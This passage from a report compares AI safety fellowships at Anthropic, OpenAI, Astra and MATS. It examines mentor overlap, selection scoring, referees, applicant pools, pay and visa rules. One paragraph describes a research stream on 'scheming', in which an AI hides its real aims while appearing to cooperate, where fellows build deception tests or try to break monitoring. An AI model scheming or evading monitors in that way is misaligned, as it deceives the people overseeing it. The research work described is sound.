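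Five of Anthropic's 15 safety mentors have no MATS connection on these lists: Leike, Alex Tamkin, Logan Graham, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and Collin Burns. They are the best candidates for independence in the part of the program most like MATS, but absence from one stream is weak evidence, because Panickssery and Warr are also absent from it and both have clear ties to MATS. Establishing that any of the five is independent would require checking earlier MATS cohorts, the other fellowships, and whether the person was once a fellow.

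Mentors who are off the list also work with people who are on it. Alwin Peng, one of the two systems mentors, and Carlini supervised a past fellows' project on AI agents that find flaws in financial contracts written as computer code. Marks and Owain Evans both mentored the Anthropic fellows who studied subliminal learning. Evans works at a nonprofit called Truthful AI and mentors in Astra.

Anthropic probably also has mentors it doesn't name. It says the program now includes mentors from a wider range of safety research. If the 33 people had mentored all 200-odd fellows so far, they would have had about six each, and the original 15 alone would have had more than 13 each. If the unnamed mentors are mostly newer staff who have never worked with MATS, the true overlap is below 60%.

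### OpenAI staff at MATS and Astra

OpenAI did not name any mentors when it announced its Safety Fellowship. The only public names are the two that Constellation gives, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. Korbak also mentors at MATS, but Wang is not on its mentor list. Two names are too few for a useful estimate of the overlap, since one more would change it from 50% to either 33% or 67%.

Much more information is available from MATS. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* tentatively lists 18 OpenAI mentors, more than either version of the Anthropic stream. Their projects include training models to resist attacks and checking whether a coding agent should get the extra permissions it asks for.

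Some of the 18 have backgrounds in the existing safety field. Gabriel Wu directed a student AI safety group at Harvard, and Korbak and Ollie Matthews both worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. Others came from outside it. Tom Dupre la Tour was a core developer of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library. Joseph Millman works on detecting and responding to attacks, and Kaiwen Wang worked at Google, Microsoft and Netflix. Their short biographies mention no earlier safety program, so mentoring at MATS may well be their first tie to one.

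If Millman also turned out to be mentoring in OpenAI's own fellowship, a count of shared names would record a link to MATS, an EA-founded program. But that link would exist because MATS had recruited an OpenAI security specialist, and it would not be evidence that OpenAI had borrowed from MATS.

The two programs describe their work in similar words. OpenAI asks its own fellows for "research ability, technical judgment, and execution," leading to a paper, benchmark or dataset. The MATS stream requires the first two and the capacity to carry out a substantial project, and it lists the same three examples of output. Most likely, one team at OpenAI wrote both descriptions or copied one from the other. That would be consistent with the programs sharing mentors, but a recruiter could also have reused an old job description.

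Constellation's Astra page lists mentors from AI companies under experimental research and mentors from the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, under strategy and governance. Three of the 11 experimental research mentors work at AI companies: Wang, Korbak and Anthropic's Joe Benton. Benton is also on Anthropic's list and in the MATS stream. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors, 13 work at Coefficient Giving and none works at a frontier AI company.

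### Google DeepMind staff and the London programs

Google DeepMind has no known safety fellowship whose mentors could be compared with those in the older programs, but its researchers do mentor in the older programs. MATS's *Google DeepMind* describes a London stream on "scheming," in which an AI system hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate, and names Victoria Krakovna as a mentor. Fellows might build a test for deceptive reasoning or try to break a monitoring method.

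Neel Nanda, who has led a team at Google DeepMind working on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it works), also runs a MATS stream. According to MATS, Nanda had worked with about 60 of its fellows by summer 2026, a number equal to nearly a tenth of all MATS alumni.

LASR Labs relies on company staff too. Of nine recent supervisors it lists, three are affiliated with Google DeepMind, one is at both Cambridge and Anthropic, and three come from the UK government's institute. One of the Google DeepMind supervisors is Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA.

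A mentor's company affiliation is a poor sign of independence from the EA-founded pipelines. McDougall built one of those pipelines, now works at a frontier company, and supervises newcomers in another of them. Panickssery went from MATS fellow to Anthropic mentor. As more alumni of the older programs take jobs at the companies, more of them will appear on the companies' mentor lists, even if nobody sets out to recruit them.

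### How MATS chooses its mentors

A researcher at Anthropic presumably becomes a mentor in the company's fellowship by arrangement with colleagues, whereas prospective mentors at MATS apply and compete for places. The MATS selection process is best documented for the winter 2024–25 cohort.

That season 87 people applied to mentor and together hoped to take about 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80. To choose among the mentors, MATS listed roughly 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and ended up with the 12 who were available. The advisers came from safety nonprofits, company safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers, and MATS looked for experience in the community concerned with existential risk from AI.

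Advisers mostly rated applicants in their own field, and the typical applicant was rated by four advisers. MATS usually accepted applicants who averaged at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to offset any bias among the advisers. It then decided how many fellows each mentor could have. For returning mentors, that depended partly on ratings from MATS's research managers and their own former fellows.

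These choices affected the subjects on offer. Interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of those accepted than of those who applied, while people working on AI control and oversight, or on tests of what models can do, made up a larger share.

MATS has since become much more selective. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026.

MATS picks advisers, who help pick mentors, who pick fellows. It calls this a "chain of trust". Its staff can't be experts in every kind of safety research, so they rely on people who are. The weakness is that the later choices depend on the choice of advisers. MATS at first kept the advisers' identities private so that they would rate people frankly. Critics objected that outsiders couldn't judge the process from a breakdown of advisers by field and employer, and MATS later named some of the advisers who agreed to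 be named.

Anthropic and MATS select mentors through different processes, but many of the same Anthropic staff mentor in both programs. MATS's selection panel has closer ties to the older safety community because it includes grantmakers and nonprofit researchers. It also includes staff from company safety teams, so the companies have some influence over who mentors at MATS. Nothing suggests that MATS has any influence over who mentors at Anthropic.

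### Whether scarce mentors make the overlap unavoidable

A defender of the company programs could say that the mentors overlap because the field is small. Supervising a fellow takes time, and only some researchers can do it well. Only Anthropic employees can be Anthropic mentors, so a MATS stream made up of Anthropic's safety researchers and a fellowship run by them would share mentors even if the two programs had never been in contact.

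This explanation is persuasive for the nine names but less so for the field as a whole, because MATS has had far more willing mentors than it could use. In winter 2024–25, mentors wanted nearly three times as many fellows as MATS could take, and by winter 2026 it was turning away almost three out of four mentors. The shortage is of mentors whom the advisers rate highly and of funded places for fellows. Some of the mentors MATS turned down might have been good supervisors for another program.

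Even where mentors are scarce, the same few people have a lot of influence over what newcomers study. Because mentors pitch most of the projects, a line of research that the nine undervalue will be harder to pursue through either route. They also help choose the fellows at MATS. The effect can grow over time, because fellows who learn one way of working may go on to teach it to others as mentors.

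Some people are involved in even more programs. Gary Abel, a biosecurity scientist listed on MATS's mentor page, has also mentored for ERA, the part-time research program SPAR and a Coefficient Giving program.

This concentration has limits. Fellows in the Anthropic stream can pitch their own projects. MATS also has streams very different from anything Anthropic offers, such as one on the mathematical and philosophical conditions for trusting an AI system, and another at the Alignment Research Center for people with strong mathematics. An applicant who dislikes the nine mentors' research has other options within MATS, but fewer in Anthropic's safety workstream, where the nine make up most of the mentor list.

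If scarcity is the main cause, the overlap should shrink as the companies bring in more mentors. Anthropic's figure barely changed, from 60% on the January list to 62% on the July list. But the public list also got shorter, so the prediction hasn't been properly tested yet.

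## What selection rewards

Anthropic, OpenAI, Astra and MATS all look mainly for people who can do research, and none requires a PhD. They differ more on motivation. MATS and Astra want applicants who care about reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic has at times asked for this too, but OpenAI's call for applicants doesn't mention it. Connections may also help. MATS is the only one of the four with detailed figures. Its applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization did much better than the rest, though about three quarters of the people mentors picked had no such referee.

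### What the programs ask for

| | Anthropic safety fellows | OpenAI | Astra | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Strong technical background | Ability matters more than credentials | Relevant technical or policy experience | Research record or relevant skills |
| Coding | Fluent Python and technical tests | Not stated | Coding test in the empirical stream | Coding test in some streams |
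| References | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two referees |
| Motivation | Reducing catastrophic risk (early 2026) | Interest in safety questions | Reducing catastrophic risk | Reducing catastrophic risk |
| Knowledge of AI safety | A plus | Not stated | Needed only for strategy and governance | Ideally equal to an introductory course |

Anthropic's minimum requirements are modest. USC Viterbi told its students that they needed strong Python skills and an interest in the company's mission, but no PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers. Anthropic also asks for a strong technical background in a field such as computer science, physics or cybersecurity, and treats research experience and open-source work as extras. Because there are many more applicants than places, these extras may well decide who gets in.

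For summer 2026, MATS described its ideal applicants as having technical research experience, generally at postgraduate level, or a background suited to AI policy. It encouraged people who fell short of this to apply anyway.

OpenAI invites applicants from the widest range of fields, including social science, privacy and human-computer interaction. These fields have their own conferences and career paths, so a strong privacy researcher may never have heard of MATS. But OpenAI also prefers work that is "empirically grounded, technically strong," which may rule out much social science. Until it is clear how many people from these fields got in, the invitation is only weak evidence of a separate route.

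All four programs want references, which need not come from the AI safety field. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, an article on a technology careers site, lists professional references among the things Anthropic applicants submit, with a résumé and work samples. A former manager at a bank could write one. MATS asks for two referees, but contacts them only if the applicant gets far enough, and then sends them a form with its own questions instead of asking for a letter.

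Anthropic and Astra have used almost the same words to describe the motivation they want in applicants. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems," and Constellation asks the same of Astra applicants. Both also look for people who want to move into AI safety full time. Constellation's work on both programs may explain the similarity.

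Later in 2026 Anthropic asked instead for people motivated by making AI "safe and beneficial for society as a whole." Someone who worries mainly about fraud or unemployment could honestly claim that motivation. The wording probably changed because the same criteria now had to suit economists and chip specialists as well as safety researchers. The new wording was also close to that of the original call, in which Anthropic said it was just as interested in newcomers with exceptional technical ability and a genuine commitment to safe and beneficial AI as in people who already knew the field.

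MATS is stricter. *How to get into MATS* says the program wants people who are committed to alignment, security and responsible governance, "not just a general career in AI," and who already know the main accounts of how AI could cause harm. The ideal summer 2026 applicant understood the field as well as someone who had taken one of BlueDot Impact's courses. The standard was much the same in 2022, when it was the EA Cambridge reading course that BlueDot grew out of.

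MATS also advises people to improve their chances by joining programs such as SPAR or ARENA, publishing their research and getting to know the alignment community. A newcomer who followed this advice would reach MATS through the older pipelines. These steps aren't required, though, and a PhD student with a good paper could skip most of them.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

According to MATS's official call, applicants filled in a form by January 18. The form took most people one to two hours. Those who advanced faced reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the stream. MATS notified successful applicants between mid-March and early April.

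*MATS fellow selection* (2026) gives a more detailed account. It is an unsigned set of 31 analyses on a public web page, dated May 10, 2026. The writer seems to have had MATS's applicant records and to have wanted to improve the selection process for the autumn cohort. The technical notes refer to an instruction file of the kind Anthropic's coding assistant uses, so an AI model may have done part of the work.

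The analysis's figures are unconfirmed, and MATS does not mention the analysis in its guides for applicants, but the figures fit what MATS has published. For example, the analysis puts the share of applicants who received offers at 5.7%, within MATS's range of about 4 to 7%. But its prose sometimes contradicts its tables. The writer claims that applicants with government referees were less likely to be selected, while the table shows they were more likely, at 12.2% against 8.3%. Two tables also give different numbers of empirical applicants who reached the mentors, 638 and 791. The figures here come from the tables.

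MATS's own descriptions are enough to establish that it tests skills, checks references and has mentors rank applicants. The unsigned analysis adds how many people each step removed and which applicants did well. According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the process ran as follows:

1. 2,203 people applied. They described their background, experience and motivation and chose one or more of five tracks.
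2. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. That left 1,991.
3. A language model then marked the remaining applications against written scoring guides. MATS used the marks to cut the group to 804.
4. Those 804 applied to particular streams. The streams took a closer look at 519 of them, usually through a work test or an interview.
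5. Mentors ranked 189 people they would be willing to take.
6. MATS made offers to 126 of the 189 and put the other 63 on a waitlist.

The marking in step 3 removed 1,187 people, more than any other step. MATS had never centralized its selection like this. In earlier cohorts, each stream reviewed its own applicants, though the previous cohort also had some central review.

For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS again tested applicants centrally before mentors saw them. Everyone took a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the empirical track could also have to take one or two standardized tests of research taste and technical skill, including a coding assessment of three to five hours.

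### How the score worked

About three quarters of the summer applicants chose the empirical track. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula that turned their marks into a single number between 0 and 4:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is itself an average:

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

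Relevance is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams they want to join, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent field and 0.60 if it is in a distant one.

Take an imaginary engineer with a 3 for research skills, 4 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills, all out of 4. Technical execution comes to 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 3.3. If the engineer's experience is in an adjacent field, the score is

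0.50 × 3 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 3.3 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.275 + 1.155 + 0.45 = 2.88.

The same marks would give a score of 3.11 with directly relevant experience and 2.51 with distant experience. Even with perfect marks for everything except research, the engineer would score only 2.90 if they came from a distant field.

The formula therefore favors people who have already worked on something close to the mentors' research, whether or not they come from effective altruism. An engineer who had spent years at Google studying the internals of language models would count as a direct match for an interpretability stream, even without having met anyone from an EA group. The formula has no separate term for motivation, earlier fellowships or referees, though a fellowship project could raise someone's mark for research skills.

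Mentors were more likely to rank applicants with higher scores. They ranked 28.7% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 0.9% of those in the bottom fifth. Part of this gap exists because most low scorers never reached a mentor. Among applicants who did, a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

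Mentors' preferences also varied by field. Interpretability mentors favored mathematics and research skills, while oversight and control mentors favored software engineering and soft skills. A single score has to compromise between these preferences, so a program that relies on it may reject someone whom one stream would have wanted.

Over three cohorts, applicants who did better on a commercial coding test were more likely to get in. Among those who became fellows, though, test results had almost no relation to how mentors later rated their work. Coding skill may still matter, because nearly everyone admitted could code well, which left little difference for the test to measure.

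Other parts of the application didn't predict performance very well either. Together, they explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Two applicants close to the cutoff could easily have swapped places.

### Referees from AI safety organizations

Applicants could name up to two referees, and an AI model sorted the referees by type of employer. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compared the results of applicants with each type of referee. At least one stream ranked 49 of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization (19.6%), compared with 7.2% of all other applicants.

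Other kinds of referee made less difference. Mentors ranked 11.3% of applicants with a referee in academic AI or machine learning, compared with 7.1% of those without one. They ranked 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an industry unrelated to AI, compared with 9.2% of the rest.

The 7.2% is slightly too low for a fair comparison because it includes people with no referee on record, many of whom had dropped out or failed an early screen. Excluding them raises the figure to 8.9%, which still leaves a large gap.

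Mentors see what referees write, so part of the explanation may be that they favor people whom their friends recommend. But stronger researchers may also have better-connected referees. Someone who does good work at a safety nonprofit gains useful experience as well as a referee in the field, and the experience alone could win them a place.

A made-up case shows how large a gap this could create. Suppose mentors ignored referees and ranked 35% of strong researchers and 4% of everyone else. Suppose half of the applicants with a safety referee were strong researchers, compared with a tenth of the others. Mentors would then rank 19.5% of applicants with a safety referee and 7.1% of those without one. These are almost exactly the real figures, even though the referees had no influence in this example.

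Separating the two explanations would require comparing equally skilled applicants with different referees. The analysis comes closest with a statistical model of the 791 empirical applicants who reached the mentors. Most of them had done well in the central scoring, so their skills should have varied less than those of the whole applicant pool. The model used only the number and type of each applicant's referees. Given one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't, it correctly identified the ranked one about 63% of the time. A prediction based only on whether an applicant had a safety referee was right about 57% of the time.

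References alone predict selection modestly, and even that may overstate their influence because the model did not include research skills. The writer also reports that fellows with safety referees received slightly better mentor ratings during the fellowship, but that other parts of the application accounted for most of the difference.

Applicants didn't need a safety referee, since 140 of the 189 people mentors ranked didn't have one. A good machine-learning researcher with academic referees had a real chance.

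The writer recommended showing mentors more prominently which applicants had a safety referee, as an easy sign of whether someone is in the field. MATS may not have followed the advice. If it did, outsiders could be at a disadvantage even if the original gap came entirely from differences in skill, because mentors would start to treat having a safety referee as evidence in itself.

### Agreement about AI risks

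MATS also asked applicants to put various risks from AI in order, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference ordering. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides the applicants into fifths by this score. Mentors ranked 3.8% of applicants in the lowest fifth, and the share rose with each fifth to 15.1% in the highest.

The scoring may reward applicants for holding the right opinions, but the reference ordering isn't public, so it is hard to say whose opinions a high score reflects. Applicants who had read a lot about AI safety would know which risks the field worries about most, whether or not they agreed, and might also have better research ideas. Others could have guessed what MATS wanted to hear.

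The link was slightly weaker among empirical applicants who reached the mentors. In that group, an applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher agreement score than one they passed over 61% of the time, compared with 65% among all applicants. Even among people in the highest fifth of agreement scores, mentors passed over about 85%.

The number of earlier AI safety activities an applicant had done barely predicted whether mentors ranked them. When a ranked applicant was compared with an unranked one, the ranked applicant had the higher count about 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. This suggests that MATS doesn't just reward people for collecting courses and fellowships.

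The count was crude, though, because it recorded how many kinds of activity applicants had ticked, such as courses or research programs, rather than how many of each they had completed. Someone with three fellowships could have the same count as someone with one. The form also mistakenly showed many applicants the wrong follow-up questions, so their answers about particular programs are unreliable. The figures therefore can't show whether ARENA graduates did better than equally skilled outsiders, which is the most important comparison for judging independence.

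Kidd's own account is consistent with the weak result for activities. In a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that MATS puts little weight on broad knowledge of the field, mostly because mentors don't necessarily ask for it. Kidd still recommended an introductory course, mainly because it helps fellows choose good projects once they are in. According to Kidd, a finished piece of research and a strong reference from an important person matter more for getting in.

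Some people in the AI safety community complain that MATS mentors now choose good coders who can't explain why advanced AI might be dangerous, and who may leave for ordinary AI jobs afterwards. Others reply that people can build useful safety tools without believing that AI threatens humanity's survival, and that senior researchers need help carrying out the ideas they already have. The complaint is some evidence that MATS does not select strictly for belief in AI risk.

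### Mentors as selectors

In a 2026 EA Forum discussion, Kidd wrote that mentors, not MATS staff, decide who becomes a fellow. Kidd was answering a suggestion that MATS admit some good applicants at random to measure how much the program helped them. Kidd replied that mentors are unpaid volunteers and MATS's main clients, and that staff can't make them take someone they don't want. Some copies of the discussion don't name the comment's author, but people replying to it address Kidd, and Kidd's forum profile lists other comments from the same exchange.

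This is true of the final choice, but MATS decides which applicants reach that stage. Of the 2,077 summer applicants who did not receive an offer, 1,399 (about two thirds) were out of the process before any stream reviewed them.

Mentors still influence the earlier steps indirectly. Kidd describes selection as a service to them. A mentor can ask applicants to do a particular research task, and MATS will find contractors or build an automated system to do the first marking. In one stream the task takes ten hours, and applicants may use AI. The unsigned analysis evaluates the central score by how well it predicts mentors' rankings. If MATS adjusts the score on that basis, it will pass along more of the kind of people mentors already choose, which saves mentors time but also repeats any bias they have.

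Some mentors also help choose other mentors. MATS lists Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind among the advisers who rated prospective mentors for two cohorts, and both take fellows. MATS ignored advisers' ratings of themselves.

At MATS, an applicant needs a mentor's approval to get in. Anthropic seems to admit people first and find them a mentor afterwards, since it describes mentor matching as something that fellows go through. If so, a mentor who works with both programs could have much more control over admission at MATS than at Anthropic. Mentors might still interview Anthropic's applicants or advise on them, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

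### What the companies have not published

No company has published comparable figures for its own fellowship. Anthropic and OpenAI list the qualities they look for, but not how much each one counts, so outsiders can't tell whether a brilliant coder with little interest in catastrophic risk would be chosen over a weaker coder who cares a lot about it.

The companies also haven't published how applicants with different referees fared. The gap at MATS can't be used to estimate the gap at the companies, because a company may trust a reference from a former employer more than MATS's mentors do. For its economics and policy fellows, Anthropic says only that it may ask for references later in the process, so references may count for less there than in the safety workstream.

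There are also no figures on how often good machine-learning researchers who are new to AI safety get into a company's fellowship, compared with equally good ones who have done a program such as ARENA. That comparison would be the best test of the company's independence.

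## Who applies and who gets in

No program appears to have published a comparison of its applicants with another program's, so the number of Anthropic or OpenAI applicants who have also tried MATS is unknown. Indirect evidence suggests that the safety research programs share many applicants. They take applications within weeks of each other, are open to people from similar fields and appear on the same opportunities boards. Some applicants describe trying several in one season. The clearest difference between the pools comes from visa rules. MATS, the older program, takes people of any nationality, while Anthropic takes only those who can already work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

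### The list that would settle it

The best evidence would come from comparing the programs' applicant lists for a single season. The programs could match scrambled email addresses, which nobody could read, and count the people who applied to more than one program. They would then repeat the count for those who got in, to find how many of a company's fellows had never applied to or attended an EA-founded program.

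Early 2026 would be a good season to choose, because one person could have sent six applications to four programs in five months. Anthropic closed applications for its May and July cohorts on January 12, and MATS closed its summer round on January 18. Anthropic then took further applications for July until April 26, according to a notice on the scholarship site Opportunity Desk (Ogar, 2026). OpenAI and Astra both closed on May 3, and MATS closed its autumn round on June 7.

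The number of shared applicants doesn't show how much two programs overlap unless the size of each pool is known. If 500 people had applied to both MATS and a company's fellowship, they would be 23% of MATS's 2,203 applicants that summer. They would be half of the company's applicants if it had 1,000, or a tenth if it had 5,000. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its total.

Constellation could probably count some of the overlap between applicant pools already, because it runs Astra and has handled applications for Anthropic's safety fellows. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, an EA Forum post updated in September 2026, mentions a shared applicant database that organizations are building but have not released. A commenter there describes agreeing to let AI safety organizations share application data, and then getting invitations to apply for jobs. A shared database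 could show the overlap more fully, but it could also make the programs less independent if reviewers at one could see that another had turned someone down.

### The people who apply to MATS

MATS is the only one of these programs with detailed figures on its applicants. These figures come from the same unsigned analysis as the selection figures and so are unconfirmed. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications and each applicant's level of education.

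| Cohort | Completed applications | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 38% | 34% | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 35% | 36% | 28% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 35% | 32% | 8% (doubtful) |

Summer applications rose by 87% in two years, and the smaller winter rounds also grew. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 429 people applied to an earlier round and 15% got in, compared with the 5.7% who received offers for summer 2026.

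Anthropic launched its fellowship during this period, and applications to MATS kept growing. That doesn't show that Anthropic attracted a separate group of people, because the totals could look the same if the same applicants were applying to more programs.

The last doctoral figure, for summer 2026, is almost certainly wrong. The education levels for that cohort add up to only 75%, while those for earlier cohorts, including the 2% of applicants with no college education, add up to between 98% and 101%. If the missing quarter of applicants all had doctorates, the true figure would be 33%.

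The analysis's conclusion that applicants are becoming less formally qualified depends on that faulty number. The table shows the opposite up to winter 2026, with the doctoral share rising from 20% to 28% and the bachelor's share falling. MATS was attracting more highly educated people before the companies had much time to compete for them.

The people MATS admitted in winter 2023–24 had similar backgrounds. About 28% had a doctorate or were working toward one, and almost half were students. When MATS asked what they would have done that winter without the program, about 37% said they would have done alignment research, about a third of them with a mentor. Another 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, so even a program with deep roots in effective altruism was drawing some people away from ordinary technology jobs.

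Anthropic describes its fellows less precisely, saying that it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and other quantitative fields. In 2023 the typical MATS fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. These lists are too similar to suggest that Anthropic recruits from a different population, but they don't rule it out, since two physicists can have very different contacts and reasons for applying.

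### Applicants who come back

About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS had applied before. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants therefore made up 46% of the people mentors wanted.

Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of newcomers were successful. The ratio is smaller than in the whole pool, but the gap in percentage points is slightly larger. These figures don't support very well the writer's view that most of the overall gap comes from the early screening and that mentors treated the two groups much alike.

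There are several possible reasons. Some returning applicants had probably spent the time between rounds doing research, and weak applicants may have given up after one rejection. Knowing the form may also help. MATS did not ask which earlier cohort people had applied to or how far they had got, so the data can't separate these explanations.

A large share of the people MATS selects had already spent at least one application cycle trying to enter the field. They would also be obvious candidates for a company fellowship. MATS's summer 2026 waitlist alone had enough people to fill Anthropic's original pilot four times. A company that selects fellows from this pool can add places to the field without bringing in anyone new.

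### Who is able to apply

Pay and immigration rules can keep people out before anyone reads their application.

| Program | Right to work | Location | Pay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic safety fellows, 2026 | Fellows must already have it, or obtain it themselves, in the US, UK or Canada | Berkeley, London or remote within those countries | $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month | 4 months |
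| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not stated in the announcement | Berkeley or remote | Monthly stipend | About 5 months |
| Astra | Visa support | Mainly in person in Berkeley | $8,400 a month | 5 months |
| MATS, winter 2027 | Support for a J-1 exchange visa | Berkeley or London; remote in exceptional cases | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | 12 weeks, then an optional extension |

Anthropic requires its fellows, even remote ones, to have the right to work in one of three countries, which excludes most people in the world. The rule still applied to the economics and policy fellows due to start in January 2027, so it isn't limited to the workstreams that Constellation has handled.

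The same programmer could apply to MATS. In its call for summer 2026, MATS said that all nationalities were eligible and that roughly half of its fellows were international. Some of those fellows may have had British or Canadian citizenship, so Anthropic's rule might exclude fewer than half of MATS fellows. People who couldn't get an American visa could work in London instead, according to the listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*.

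OpenAI's rules are harder to establish because it left the details of eligibility and pay for the application form. Scholars World, a website that collects scholarship notices, says the program pays $3,850 a week, offers visa support and accepts people from all countries. Anthropic pays the same amount, so the site may have confused the two programs. The rates could also match because Constellation works with both companies. If OpenAI lets people work remotely from any country, its fellowship would be much more open internationally than Anthropic's.

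Higher pay probably makes the company fellowships more attractive to people with mortgages or children. Anthropic offers about two and a half times as much cash as MATS, although MATS also covers housing and food. In 2023 MATS said most of its fellows could earn significantly more as interns in industry, and it hoped the difference would deter people who weren't serious about safety.

MATS later surveyed its alumni and found that, on average, they would have taken part for $2,160 a month, and 35% would have done it for free. MATS cut its rate from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it pay for about 18 more fellows. But MATS acknowledged that the survey couldn't include people who had stayed away because of the money, and it had heard of one such person. There may be many more among mid-career engineers, the people a better-paid company fellowship is most likely to add.

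Program dates also affect who can apply, especially among students. The summer MATS program runs from June to August and fits into a long university vacation. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, which is harder to fit in, and the first OpenAI fellowship runs from September to February, across two academic terms. A student would usually need to take leave, finish a degree first or drop out.

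All four programs are open to people at different career stages. MATS accepts undergraduates, experienced engineers and senior policymakers, and Constellation says many of Astra's most successful fellows came from neighboring fields. The older programs might therefore also have accepted an Anthropic applicant who had never worked on machine learning.

### Where the programs advertise

In 2023, MATS advertised mostly to people who already knew the field. It relied on word of mouth, AI safety chat groups, the EA Forum and LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. It also used the job boards of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that grew out of effective altruism. MATS asked people interested in its summer program how they had heard of it, and 381 replied. MATS concluded that its fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective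 altruism communities.

That year MATS also tried a post on Twitter and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It expected these to lower the average quality of applicants, but neither had yet brought in a large number of them.

MATS has since advertised much more widely. It sponsored The Cognitive Revolution, a general podcast about AI, to promote its summer 2026 cohort. In June, *Apply by Jun. 7* (Dhan, 2026) advertised the autumn cohort on an academic mailing list for discrete mathematics and algorithms. Many readers of that list probably had no connection with effective altruism. The links in the message were tagged with the list's name, so MATS could count the applicants who came from it.

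The company programs have reached general audiences too. USC Viterbi promoted Anthropic's program to graduating engineering students, and Built In described it to people looking for technology jobs. Ogar posted a notice about it on a site that also lists programs for young African leaders, although Anthropic's work requirement would exclude many of the site's visitors. But Opportunity Desk (2026) also carried a notice for MATS, so a reader who found one program there could easily have found the other.

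Effective altruism's opportunities board has listed all four programs. Its entry for OpenAI, *Safety Fellowship*, summarizes the company's call for applications and includes a note that the source doesn't specify visa requirements. The entry for Constellation's fellowship lists the pay and visa support. People looking for work through the movement could learn about the company fellowships there, though it isn't known how many applied. The descriptions are labeled as AI-generated, so the companies may not have asked for the listings.

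Anthropic addressed part of this audience itself with its first call for applications, which appeared on LessWrong in December 2024. MATS recommends the 80,000 Hours job board and the effective altruism board to prospective applicants, so someone who follows that advice after a rejection from MATS may well find Anthropic's or OpenAI's program next.

The companies probably attract some applicants through their fame, which MATS lacks. A software engineer who uses Claude every day may look at Anthropic's jobs page without having heard of an AI safety fellowship. If Anthropic published how applicants found its program, readers could see how large this group is.

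### People who tried several programs

In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a recent University of Virginia graduate describes being turned down by Astra and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, then getting into the stream that OpenAI's safety team runs at MATS. That route would be unlikely if the fellowships were separate from the effective altruist pipelines.

The applicant had written three papers on mathematics and automated planning and was working as a software intern, but had no machine-learning experience on their résumé. They did not get into OpenAI's own fellowship. They also applied to nine streams of MATS, an EA-founded program, and got into one with OpenAI mentors.

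This case doesn't show that MATS is generally more open to newcomers. The writer attributes the result partly to luck. They spent 20 to 25 hours on written answers for MATS and thought their essay had earned them the OpenAI interview, so the reviewers may have seen better evidence of their ability than the earlier programs did. They also chose MATS partly for its reputation in the AI safety community, so they already had some familiarity with the field. Joining meant giving up a master's program in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon.

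Other accounts also show people choosing between programs. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* is by an applicant who won the support of five of the cohort's 40 mentors but took another opportunity. A fellow in the winter 2023–24 cohort told MATS that they would otherwise have done Astra or, failing that, their doctoral research.

The EA Forum post on rejections suggests that such choices are common, at least among the people its author knows. The author and several colleagues collected rejection letters from 20 organizations, including MATS, Constellation, Pivotal and SPAR. The post also groups programs by how much preparation they require, with MATS, Astra and the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships on the same level and ARENA, LASR Labs, ERA and Pivotal one level below. The author placed the programs with help from an AI model and says the placements are based partly on impressions. A commenter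 objected to ERA being placed next to SPAR, which is part-time.

If applicants think about the programs in this way, many will treat ARENA or SPAR as preparation for Anthropic as well as for MATS. The companies would then be taking people the older programs had trained, even if they ignored where applicants had studied.

All of these accounts come from people who use the movement's forums or took part in MATS. A security engineer who saw Anthropic's advertisement, applied nowhere else and got in would have little reason to write about it on LessWrong. The accounts are good evidence that some people apply to more than one of the programs, but they can't show what share of applicants do.

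### Fellows' earlier programs

Public biographies are another way to measure the overlap, because many researchers list their earlier fellowships, degrees and jobs. The fellows whom Anthropic credits on its research are the place to start.

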